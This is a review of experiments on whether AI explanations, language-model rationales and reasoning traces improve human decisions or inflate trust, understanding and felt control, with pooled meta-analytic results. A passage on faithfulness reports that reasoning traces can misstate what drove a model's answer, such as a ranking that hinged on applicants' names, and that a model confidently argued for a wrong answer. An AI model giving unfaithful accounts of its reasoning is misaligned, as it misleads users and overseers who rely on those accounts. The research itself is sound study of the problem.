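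In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations from a language model raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust. The statistical analysis is consistent with the feeling of understanding producing the trust. But the researchers acknowledge that it can't establish the cause, because they measured this feeling without varying it independently.

### Explanations that nobody has read

Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people can feel they understand an algorithm better merely because they believe an explanation is available, even when they have not read it. This feeling could lead them to rely on the algorithm's recommendations without good reason.

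This result demonstrates an illusion more clearly than the loan study does. People who explore feature attributions may learn something about how the algorithm works, so a rise in their ratings could be partly justified, but people who read nothing have no such justification. The result is also hard to reconcile with the cost-benefit account of over-reliance, which implies that an explanation has no effect on people who ignore it. If Ostinelli and colleagues are right, a "Why this result?" link could increase reliance even if nobody clicked on it.

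Ostinelli and colleagues attribute the effect to empowerment. They argue that being able to get an explanation makes people feel capable, and that people mistake this feeling for understanding. The effect depended on whether people thought the explanation would help them use the algorithm more effectively, which fits this account. It also depended on the target of the explanation.

A simpler possibility is that people confuse what they know with what they could look up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes this as a likely cause of the illusion of explanatory depth, and mentions search engines and AI systems as sources that people can easily treat as part of their own knowledge. Some participants may also have taken a question about whether they understood the algorithm to mean whether they could find out how it worked. They would then be right that they could find an explanation,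 but still wrong to rely on the algorithm for that reason.

### Choice and the illusion of control

In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue that explanations make people feel that they understand a system, and that people then mistake this feeling for the ability to intervene. They imagine someone who keeps asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome, believing that understanding the prediction will help to prevent the outcome, even though it depends on things this person can't change. The argument is plausible, but they offer no data for it, and most experiments on felt control have studied choices or settings instead of explanations.

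The psychologist Ellen Langer, who also led the copying machine study, introduced the term "illusion of control" in 1975 for the belief that you influence an outcome more than you do. In her best-known experiments, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to sell or exchange it than people who had been given one. Langer took this to mean that choosing made them feel more likely to win, although every ticket had the same chance.

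In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons point out that Langer's participants may have had other reasons to keep their tickets. The tickets showed football players, letters or symbols, so people could pick one they liked. They may also have expected to feel worse about giving up a winning ticket if they had picked it themselves. Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants to test whether choice makes people feel luckier.

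The first nine experiments, seven with lotteries and two with chocolates that looked identical, found no effect of choice. In one lottery, people rated their chance of winning at 5.49 out of 9 if they had chosen their numbers and 5.45 if a computer had. In another, both groups bet an average of 21 cents of a 50-cent bonus. The stakes were deliberately small because earlier research had found the illusion of control more readily with small stakes.

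The next two experiments checked that the measures could detect a real difference. When six lottery numbers had the same chance of winning, people bet 18 cents on average whether or not they had chosen their number. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, choosers bet 25 cents and the others bet 20. People felt more likely to win when choosing gave them an actual advantage.

Four later experiments did seem to show an illusion. People estimated the chance that their box contained a $1 bonus. With three boxes, those who had chosen their box put the chance at 35.6% on average, and those who had not put it at 32.1%. But a gap like this can appear without choice changing anyone's mind. Suppose a quarter of people believe from the start that the middle box has a 50% chance and the other two have 25% each, while everyone else gives each box one chance in three. If the believers can choose, they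 take the middle box, and the average estimate among choosers is

0.75 × 33.3% + 0.25 × 50% = 37.5%.

If a computer assigns the boxes at random, the believers get the middle box only a third of the time, so the average is 33.3%.

The last two experiments tested this explanation by asking some people for their estimates before they had a box. A third of them in one experiment and a quarter in the other already thought that some boxes were more likely to win, although the researchers had told them otherwise. People's estimates for their favourite box were no higher after they chose, so choosing had not created an illusion but had let superstitious people take the box they already believed in.

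These results remove much of the support for the idea that even a meaningless choice makes people feel in control. They don't rule out every illusion of control, because Klusowski and colleagues did not test other possible causes, such as competition, familiarity or taking an active part in a task. An explanation that only gives reasons for a prediction doesn't offer a choice, so Langer's lottery experiments provide little evidence about its effects.

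### Settings that do nothing

Software can also give people controls that don't work. In *The illusion of control* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2018), people used a social media feed with settings, some of which behaved randomly. They felt more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. They often held themselves responsible for unexpected results. Yet the settings on the social media services they already used made little difference to their satisfaction.

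*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025) repeated part of this work with a much broader group of people. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues recruited from a sample of American adults drawn at random from a national list of addresses, and kept 762 people after discarding many poor-quality responses. Each person browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that showed a random selection, and some had no setting.

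Vaccaro and colleagues' non-working slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new experiment, the largest difference between any two groups was only 0.13 points on the same scale, between a working slider and a randomly ordered feed with no slider, so the non-working slider had an even smaller effect.

One possible reason is that the original experiment showed only ten posts at a time, so moving even a fake slider had the real benefit of bringing up new posts. In the later experiment, people could get more posts by scrolling.

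Hsu and colleagues also examined why a fake control might please people. A button that swapped the first two threads made no practical difference to satisfaction, which suggests that people don't simply enjoy clicking things. Shuffling the feed for people without a slider didn't help either, so they weren't just enjoying the variety. Only people who used a slider seemed slightly more satisfied, apparently because they felt more in control. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, although the range of plausible values just included no effect. The researchers think people expected the slider to improve the feed and judged it accordingly.

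The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the small overall effect. Hsu and colleagues randomly assigned who got a slider, but participants chose whether to use it, and only 64 of the 226 with a fake slider did. Those who used it may have been easier to please to begin with. The analysis adjusted for people's general sense of control over their lives and their familiarity with social media, but this can't remove every such difference.

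In follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, people with a slider felt more in control even if they never touched it, although they were no more satisfied with the feed. Hsu and colleagues suggest that these users meant they could have changed the feed, not that they had. The main experiment showed no such effect, so this result may be due to chance. If the effect is real, it resembles the response to an unread explanation, since in both cases people respond to an option they haven't used.

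Real but limited control can have a larger effect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose between using an imperfect algorithm's forecasts and making their own. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. Their forecasts were better as a result, because the algorithm was more accurate than they were.

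People can value being able to adjust a forecast slightly without being under an illusion. But if they accept an algorithm almost as readily when they can make only tiny adjustments as when they can make large ones, their acceptance does not depend much on how far they can correct its mistakes. A company could allow the same small adjustments to a bad algorithm's forecasts, and its customers might then accept forecasts they couldn't correct.

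### Do explanations make people feel in control?

*The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) provides the most direct evidence. Participants made decisions with an automated system. The researchers varied how reliable and explicable the system was and measured participants' sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Participants had a stronger sense of agency with the most explicable system.

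This shows that making a system easier to understand can increase felt control, but not that the increase was unjustified. Explicability also affected how well participants regulated their effort in controlling the task, so they may have felt more in control partly because they were. *I think you need help! Here's why* (2024) reports a clearer benefit from explanations. People played a game in which software read their facial expressions and offered help when they seemed to need it. The software made mistakes, but explanations helped players understand it and gave them more actual control over it.

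People working with automation can feel control that they don't have. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022) reports an experiment in which people pressed a key to stop a moving circle near a goal. In 86% of trials, the circle stopped automatically, whatever they did, and the researchers had told them that such trials would occur. In half of these trials, the circle flashed white when people pressed the key. They felt more responsible for stopping the circle when it flashed, although their keypress had not stopped it.

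The flash was feedback rather than an explanation, but some explanations also give feedback. Chromik and colleagues let people change the details of an imaginary loan applicant and see how the predicted risk changed. A loan officer who uses such a tool controls what appears on the screen, and might feel that she has more influence over whether real borrowers repay. Neither experiment tested whether this happens. Explanations that respond to the user seem more likely to inflate felt control than a fixed list of reasons, because they resemble the settings and keypresses whose effects people already misjudge.

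In the car-price experiment by Matschak and colleagues, however, people who found the system more transparent tended to hold it more responsible for the outcome. This is some evidence against the idea that explanations make people feel in charge, though it is only a correlation.

In *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) predict that heavy explanation lowers people's sense of control. They argue that explanations make people question their own reasoning, which uses up working memory, the limited store of information people hold in mind while thinking. They predict that people with too much to process will feel less in control and eventually stop using the system.

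Their model treats the sense of control as a quantity that drifts up or down over time, with random fluctuations. Its average rate of growth depends on *I*, the amount of explanation, on a scale from 0 to 5:

*μ*(*I*) = 0.10 − 0.05*I* − 0.01*I*².

With no explanation, the sense of control grows at a rate of 0.10. It grows more slowly, at 0.04, when *I* = 1, and shrinks when *I* is above about 1.53. At *I* = 4 the rate is −0.26, and the model predicts that a typical user will give up after about 25 minutes.

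No human data support this prediction yet. Margondai and Mouloua ran thousands of simulations and describe the results as validation, but the simulations used the same equations as the theory. The simulations can therefore confirm the algebra but can't show that people behave this way. The model also assumes its central claim, since both terms containing *I* have minus signs. Margondai and Mouloua report that an experiment with people is under way.

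The increase in felt control that Vantrepotte and colleagues observed counts against the model as it stands, at least for short tasks. The two can't be reconciled by supposing that a little explanation raises felt control and a lot lowers it, because in the model even the smallest explanation slows the growth of felt control. Overload could still become a problem for a doctor who has to read long explanations throughout a shift.

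The evidence that explanations give people an unjustified feeling of control is much weaker than the evidence that they give people an unjustified feeling of understanding. Ostinelli and colleagues showed that an explanation nobody has read can make people feel they understand an algorithm. The clearest illusion of control came from a flash on a screen, and the experiment on explicability didn't establish that the added feeling of control was false. A better test would be to give explanations to a random half of users who have no influence over the outcome, then ask all of them how much influence they think they have. Any difference between the groups would be an illusion that the explanations had caused.

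Even a proven illusion of control would not always lead to over-reliance. People who feel in control may accept a system's output because they expect to catch its mistakes, but they may also overrule correct outputs, as some employees do with models they think they understand. Experiments therefore need to record whether people accept or overrule correct and incorrect outputs, as well as how they feel.

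## Experiments with written explanations from language models

A language model can defend a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why "yes" was the correct answer to the question of whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The correct answer is no, but ChatGPT wrote a confident paragraph arguing for yes.

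The main difference between a feature attribution and a written rationale is that the attribution is calculated from the predictive system, while the rationale is more text from a language model. The attribution is therefore at least an attempt to describe how the system reached its output, whereas the rationale is usually an argument that the answer is right. For this reason, Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean supporting details for an answer, without assuming that these describe how the model arrived at it. Users often do assume this. Nine of the 16 people whom Kim and colleagues watched using ChatGPT took its responses as a fairly accurate account of how it had reached its answers.

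Training may also make written rationales more convincing. Developers often tune language models on people's ratings of responses, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones.

### Fact-checking with GPT-3.5

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on the problem, in which 80 people each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a collection that other volunteers had written to fool fact-checkers. Some people saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation based on those passages, or both. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

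| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

People who read explanations were about as accurate overall (74%) as people who read passages (73%), and they took less than half the time. But they did much worse on the claims that GPT-3.5 had misjudged, which the averages don't show.

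Each group had 16 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Nobody saw GPT-3.5's verdict without its reasons, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the reasons. In the experiment with deliberately deceptive explanations, most of the harm came from the verdict.

People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, one claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled this false, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

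### The effects of sources

Kim and colleagues studied the effect of reasons separately from the effect of the answer. They began in June 2024 with the 16 ChatGPT users, who each answered three questions while thinking aloud. When ChatGPT's first response was right, people ended up agreeing with it in 33 of 34 cases. When it was wrong, they agreed in nine of 13. In those nine cases, they were about as confident as when they agreed with a correct response.

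People then retried the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT for a step-by-step explanation or for reasons it might be wrong. Their answers stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Checking sources seemed to help more. Over both rounds, people reached the right answer despite a wrong response from ChatGPT 11 times, and in seven of these they had looked at sources.

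In the main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, using responses from an imaginary system called Theta. Each response gave an answer, which was wrong half the time, and could also include an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Kim and colleagues had prepared the responses with GPT-4o and taken the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

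| Theta's response | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so without help, people preferred the wrong answers. Averaged over responses with and without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about nine points and of wrong answers by about seven, so they persuaded people almost equally whether the answer was right or wrong. Averaged over responses with and without explanations, sources raised acceptance of right answers by four points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by eight, so they helped people tell the two apart.

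People could not distinguish good reasons from bad ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated explanations without sources at 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a right answer, 71% wanted to ask one if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was. For wrong answers, the share fell from 65% to 28%. This partly supports Nguyen's argument that a feeling of clarity stops people from inquiring further. However, people may have had less to ask because an explanation already answers the obvious question, "why?"

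It is less clear how the sources worked. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, so most of those who looked still accepted the wrong answer. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, since people chose whether to click. Some participants wrote that links made a response more credible just by being there. That did little harm here because the links were genuine and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues warn that broken or invented ones could increase over-reliance.

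### Contradictions and omissions

Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The explanation about Brazil gave the country's population as about 213 million, roughly half of the 430 million it gave for South America. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one.

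The comparison is suggestive at best, because the contradictions occurred naturally and in only three questions, and those questions may have been easier. Even if the effect is real, seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted the flaws themselves. They showed each of 800 people one picture with a short description, a verdict on whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable, and reasoning by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that could interpret images. People then said whether the reasoning contained an error:

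| Reasoning | Share who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 16% |
| Missing step | 39% |
| Invented detail | 66% |
| Contradiction | 69% |

Confident wording made errors harder to notice. People reported errors 41% of the time when the reasoning used words such as "definitely", compared with 50% when it used words such as "might". Their trust in the system hardly changed. Asking people directly about errors probably made them check more carefully than they normally would.

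Park and colleagues then examined reasoning from six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that missing steps were the most common flaw. A lack of contradictions is therefore little reassurance, though finding one is still a useful warning. For example, a consistent rationale for a diagnosis may omit the symptom that counts against it.

### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. The researchers selected questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right.

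The researchers measured discrimination by picking one right and one wrong answer at random and calculating how often people were more confident in the right one. Guessing would score 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities, which people couldn't see, scored 75% to 78%. The models had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

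In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation between questions. Some explanations were only a statement of about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Others added a justification. Short versions typically had 24 to 34 words and long ones 64 to 115, depending on the model. Confidence rose with length, but the increase was unwarranted because discrimination did not improve, at 57% for the bare statement and 54% for the long explanation.

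People responded sensibly to stated uncertainty. They were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure", although the researchers had assigned these phrases regardless of the model's actual confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the phrase happened to match that confidence, people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On the multiple-choice questions, however, their final answers were no more accurate. They seem to have known too little about the subjects to correct the answers they doubted.

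### Evidence beside the explanation

The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment led to other websites, and most people ignored them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) instead put the evidence on the same screen as the model's verdict. The 208 participants assessed eight claims with help from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model whose verdicts were wrong half the time. For each claim, they could open the two documents the model had used, then choose to use its verdict or do more research.

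Everyone saw the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the model was or wasn't certain.

| Explanation | Used right predictions | Used wrong predictions | Opened both documents for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

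The type of explanation had no statistically significant effect on whether people used the predictions. Warren and colleagues conclude that written explanations need not cause over-reliance when people have access to evidence. But everyone had access to evidence, so the experiment could not test whether that access made the difference. Explanations of the verdict raised the use of wrong predictions by four points, close to the seven in Kim and colleagues' larger experiment. The results are compatible with either a small harm or none.

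Explanations made people read less of the evidence. This may be efficient if the explanation summarises the evidence correctly, but people who skip the evidence can't check whether it does. Some participants used both, and noticed errors in the model's reasoning when its explanation didn't match the evidence.

The task also favoured caution. In early trials, people read the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so Warren and colleagues set a limit of five minutes per claim and had participants choose between using the prediction and doing more research, instead of between true and false. Participants lost nothing by choosing more research, but at work it would take time, and people might accept more wrong predictions to avoid it.

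Sun, one of the study's four researchers, reprinted it as a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). The chapter reports the same experiment, so it does not independently confirm the results.

### Whether displayed reasoning is faithful

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, often called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, seems more like a record of how the model reached its answer than a justification written afterwards. Sun distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely it reflects the model's underlying computation, from its plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable people find it. An explanation can be unfaithful even when it is highly plausible, so a reasoning trace may not be an accurate record.

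Suppose a model ranks two job applicants, and changing only their names would reverse the ranking. If its reasoning discusses their experience but not their names, that reasoning is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds. An employer who reads it would be in the same position as the law students who trusted a biased bail model because its explanation left out race and gender.

Recent evidence indicates that reasoning traces are sometimes unfaithful. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites several studies on this point, including *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025). It also cites research in which models produced correct answers despite traces with no meaning that a reader could follow, and in which a trace's correctness was only loosely related to the answer's. Much of this second body of research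 comes from Palod and colleagues' own group, which has argued against treating traces as thoughts.

None of this shows that traces are always unfaithful, but nobody has a dependable way to tell which ones are. Sun's thesis includes a framework for checking whether existing measures of faithfulness are reliable. Ordinary users are even less able to judge, because they can't inspect the model. They often don't see the trace either, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show what appears to be a summary.

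How much an unfaithful explanation matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A mathematical proof is right if every step is valid, however the model reached its answer. But an employer who wants to know whether a model discriminated needs to know what caused its answer, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation could be worse than none.

### Whether seeing the reasoning raises reliance

Palod and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning traces on 125 people who had finished high school but had no specialist training. Each saw eight difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants judged whether each one was right.

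| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Separate argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |

A fifth group saw arguments on both sides. The paper's abstract states that traces and separate arguments increased acceptance whether or not the answer was correct. The results don't support this for traces, because people who saw them accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. Only the separate argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and the increase was much larger for right ones.

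These results don't establish that traces help. Each group had 25 people, who each judged four right and four wrong answers, so even a 15-point change in the gap could be due to chance. The main results include no significance tests. People's judgments did vary greatly with their opinion of the trace. Those who found it helpful judged 56% of answers correctly and accepted 87%, while those who didn't judged 67% correctly and accepted 36%. A muddled trace may be a useful warning, or people may have disliked the traces of answers they already doubted.

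*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found a more consistent effect on agreement. People agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 90.0% with brief reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning. In another phase, participants had information about personality fit that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed less often, as they should, but seeing the AI's reasoning weakened this caution. Agreement was 77.3% without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning.

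The effect is small but worrying, because spotting what a system has left out is one of the main things a person can contribute. Agreement rates alone don't show how often the extra agreement was mistaken. The amount of text made no reliable difference, unlike in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

Signs of hesitation in a trace could make people more careful. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display reasoning traces, some people reported more doubt after reading repeated self-checks. Most of the others felt understanding the reasoning made them more confident. The questions were easy and people got nearly all of them right, so the study can't show whether either reaction was justified. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites an experiment in which highlighting a model's reasoning helped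 people recognise right answers but also made wrong ones more persuasive.

### Older models and frequent errors

These experiments used models that are now well behind the best available, and most of them set the error rate artificially high.

| Experiment | Model that gave the reasons | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 78% |
| Steyvers and colleagues | GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, GPT-4o mini | 50–63%, on selected questions |
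| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o | 50%, by design |
| Park and colleagues | GPT-4V | 50%, by design |
| Warren and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 50%, by design |
| Palod and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | 50%, by design |

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their 50% was much worse than the systems of the time could manage, and current models would get far fewer of these questions wrong. This changes how useful explanations appear to be. In their experiment, explanations raised average accuracy by only about one point, because the gain on right answers and the loss on wrong ones nearly cancelled out. If the same explanations came from a system that was right 95% of the time and had the same effects, accuracy would rise by

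0.95 × 8.8 − 0.05 × 6.7 ≈ 8.0 points.

Sources would raise it by about 4.2 points, so explanations would look almost twice as good. But explanations would still make people more likely to accept each wrong answer, while sources would make them less likely to.

The effects might change with more capable models, however, since people may check less when errors are rare. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Many people who rejected GPT-3.5's wrong explanations did so because the text contradicted itself, and a more capable model is likely to contradict itself less often.

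## What the studies show when pooled

Many of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a change of a few percentage points. A meta-analysis can help by averaging the results of many studies, with more weight on the more precise results.

Because studies use different tasks and scales, meta-analysts usually convert each result to a standardised mean difference. This is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals in those groups vary. In Alufaisan and colleagues' income task, for example, people averaged 73% with explanations and 70% with predictions alone. The standard deviation was 10.6 points, so the effect was 3 / 10.6 = 0.28. In their reoffending task, people did worse with explanations, and the effect was −0.55. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

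### Small gains in accuracy

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles that tested explainable AI (XAI) on tasks in which each decision was either right or wrong. People who received advice with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who received no advice. Most of this benefit came from the advice. Among 7,706 participants, those who received an explanation with their advice did only 0.09 standard deviations better than those who received advice alone (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, that is a gain of less than one point.

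Even this gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as an unclear method of randomisation or the removal of participants after the researchers had assigned them to groups. The studies with more problems reported larger benefits from explanations:

| Risk of bias | Effect of adding an explanation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
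| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The effect in the studies with a low risk of bias is not statistically significant, but its interval includes 0.09 as well as zero, so these studies don't prove that explanations are useless. Only four of the 33 studies in the 27 articles had a high risk of bias. Without those four, the overall effect was 0.07, just short of significance.

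The type of explanation made no detectable difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals range from a modest harm to a modest benefit. Haag suggests that an explanation's fit with the task matters more than its type, but did not test this. The analysis covered only these three types, so its results may not apply to written rationales, which had some of the clearest effects in individual experiments.

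An earlier analysis reached a similar average from much less data. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found nine suitable articles, six of which compared advice with and without an explanation. The average effect was 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. They estimated that the true effect in a new study would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74, so a developer who adds explanations to a new product can't assume that the effect will be close to the average.

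The two analyses differ in how they treat confidence scores. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation, and the most heavily weighted result in their comparison came from a task in which people identified dog breeds with or without such a score. Their definition also excluded Bansal and colleagues' experiments, one of the clearer cases of indiscriminate persuasion, from this comparison, because everyone in those experiments who received advice also saw a confidence score. Haag instead counted advice with only a confidence score as unexplained. Haag's choice is more useful for deciding whether explanations are worth adding, since a confidence score is usually easier to provide.

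Schemmer and colleagues also found that the effect of explained advice varied with the kind of data. Compared with having no help, the effect was 0.72 on tasks that used text and 0.01 on tasks that used tables of data. Since the comparison was with no help, this difference may come from the advice and not from the explanations. Alufaisan and colleagues had noticed a similar division between intuitive tasks and tables of facts about people.

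### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined whether people working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. Across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, the combination did better on average than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence scores from the AI made a significant difference to either result.

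This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's. Haag compared groups within the same experiment, while Vaccaro and colleagues compared conditions with explanations to conditions without them, often from different experiments. Those conditions could differ in many other ways. For instance, researchers might be more likely to add explanations when a task is hard.

The shortfall against the better partner is also not a sign of over-trust. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Anyone who accepted every AI verdict would have scored 73%, so more trust would have improved people's scores. Because there were only two possible answers, people who finished four points below the AI must have rejected about four more right verdicts than wrong ones in every 100 reviews.

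The same experiment included a task with pictures of birds, in which people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. This fits the general pattern across the studies. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone (an effect of 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the system.

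People might also learn when to overrule a system if they found out which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone. With explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the interval, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

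This could be part of the reason explanations have so little effect on average. If people never learn whether the system was right, they can't discover which kinds of reasons accompany its mistakes. But the result for explanations combined with feedback rests on 24 of the 370 effects in the analysis, and Berger and colleagues point out that no study randomly varied whether people received feedback. Caution is also warranted because, in experiments by Alufaisan and colleagues and by Khanna and colleagues, explanations didn't help people reject wrong advice even though they learned the right answer after each case.

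### Somewhat higher trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a positive correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. They report a correlation of 0.204 from a model that assumes the true correlation is the same in every study, and 0.196 from a model that allows it to vary. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and one of 0.20 means differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

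It is tempting to compare this with the effect on accuracy. A correlation *r* between being in one of two equal groups and some outcome corresponds to a standardised mean difference of

2*r* / √(1 − *r*²),

which is about 0.41 when *r* is 0.20. That would make the effect on trust more than four times Haag's 0.09 for accuracy.

The positive correlation is believable, but its size is too uncertain to support a precise comparison. The formula applies only if each correlation comes from comparing people who had explanations with people who didn't. If some come from asking people how explainable they found a system, a general liking for technology could raise their ratings of both explainability and trust. Atf and Lewis also combined different measures of trust. Averaging stated trust with reliance, for instance, would make it unclear which had gone up. In addition, 30 of their 90 studies were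 qualitative. Qualitative studies don't normally produce a correlation, so including them requires a good deal of judgement.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies but did not average their results. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. In one study, heatmaps on mammograms made radiologists more accurate when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, though the overall difference between the groups was not significant. Romeo and Conti searched specifically for research on automation bias and over-reliance, and they excluded conference papers, where much of the work on explanations appears. Their review is therefore better evidence of how explanations can fail than of how often they do.

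People may also put more trust in less useful explanations. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people judged the fat content of meals. Explanations that gave similar examples helped people notice the AI's mistakes more than rules did, but people preferred the rules and trusted them more.

### Why the averages can't settle the matter

A small gain in accuracy alongside somewhat higher trust could mean that explanations cause over-trust, or that they help people a little and earn a little more trust as a result. The accuracy and trust results also come mostly from different studies, so the explanations that raised trust may not be the ones that left accuracy almost unchanged.

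Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, each decision has two possible answers, and adding an explanation raises users' accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, about what an effect of 0.09 would mean. By the accuracy rule given earlier, very different changes in behaviour could produce this gain:

| What the explanation does | Change in acceptance of right outputs | Change in acceptance of wrong outputs | Change in accuracy |
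|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people spot mistakes | None | −3 points | +0.9 points |
| Makes every output slightly more convincing | +2.25 points | +2.25 points | +0.9 points |
| Makes wrong outputs much more convincing | +6 points | +11 points | +0.9 points |

A meta-analysis of accuracy can't distinguish between these cases, and two of them involve more over-reliance.

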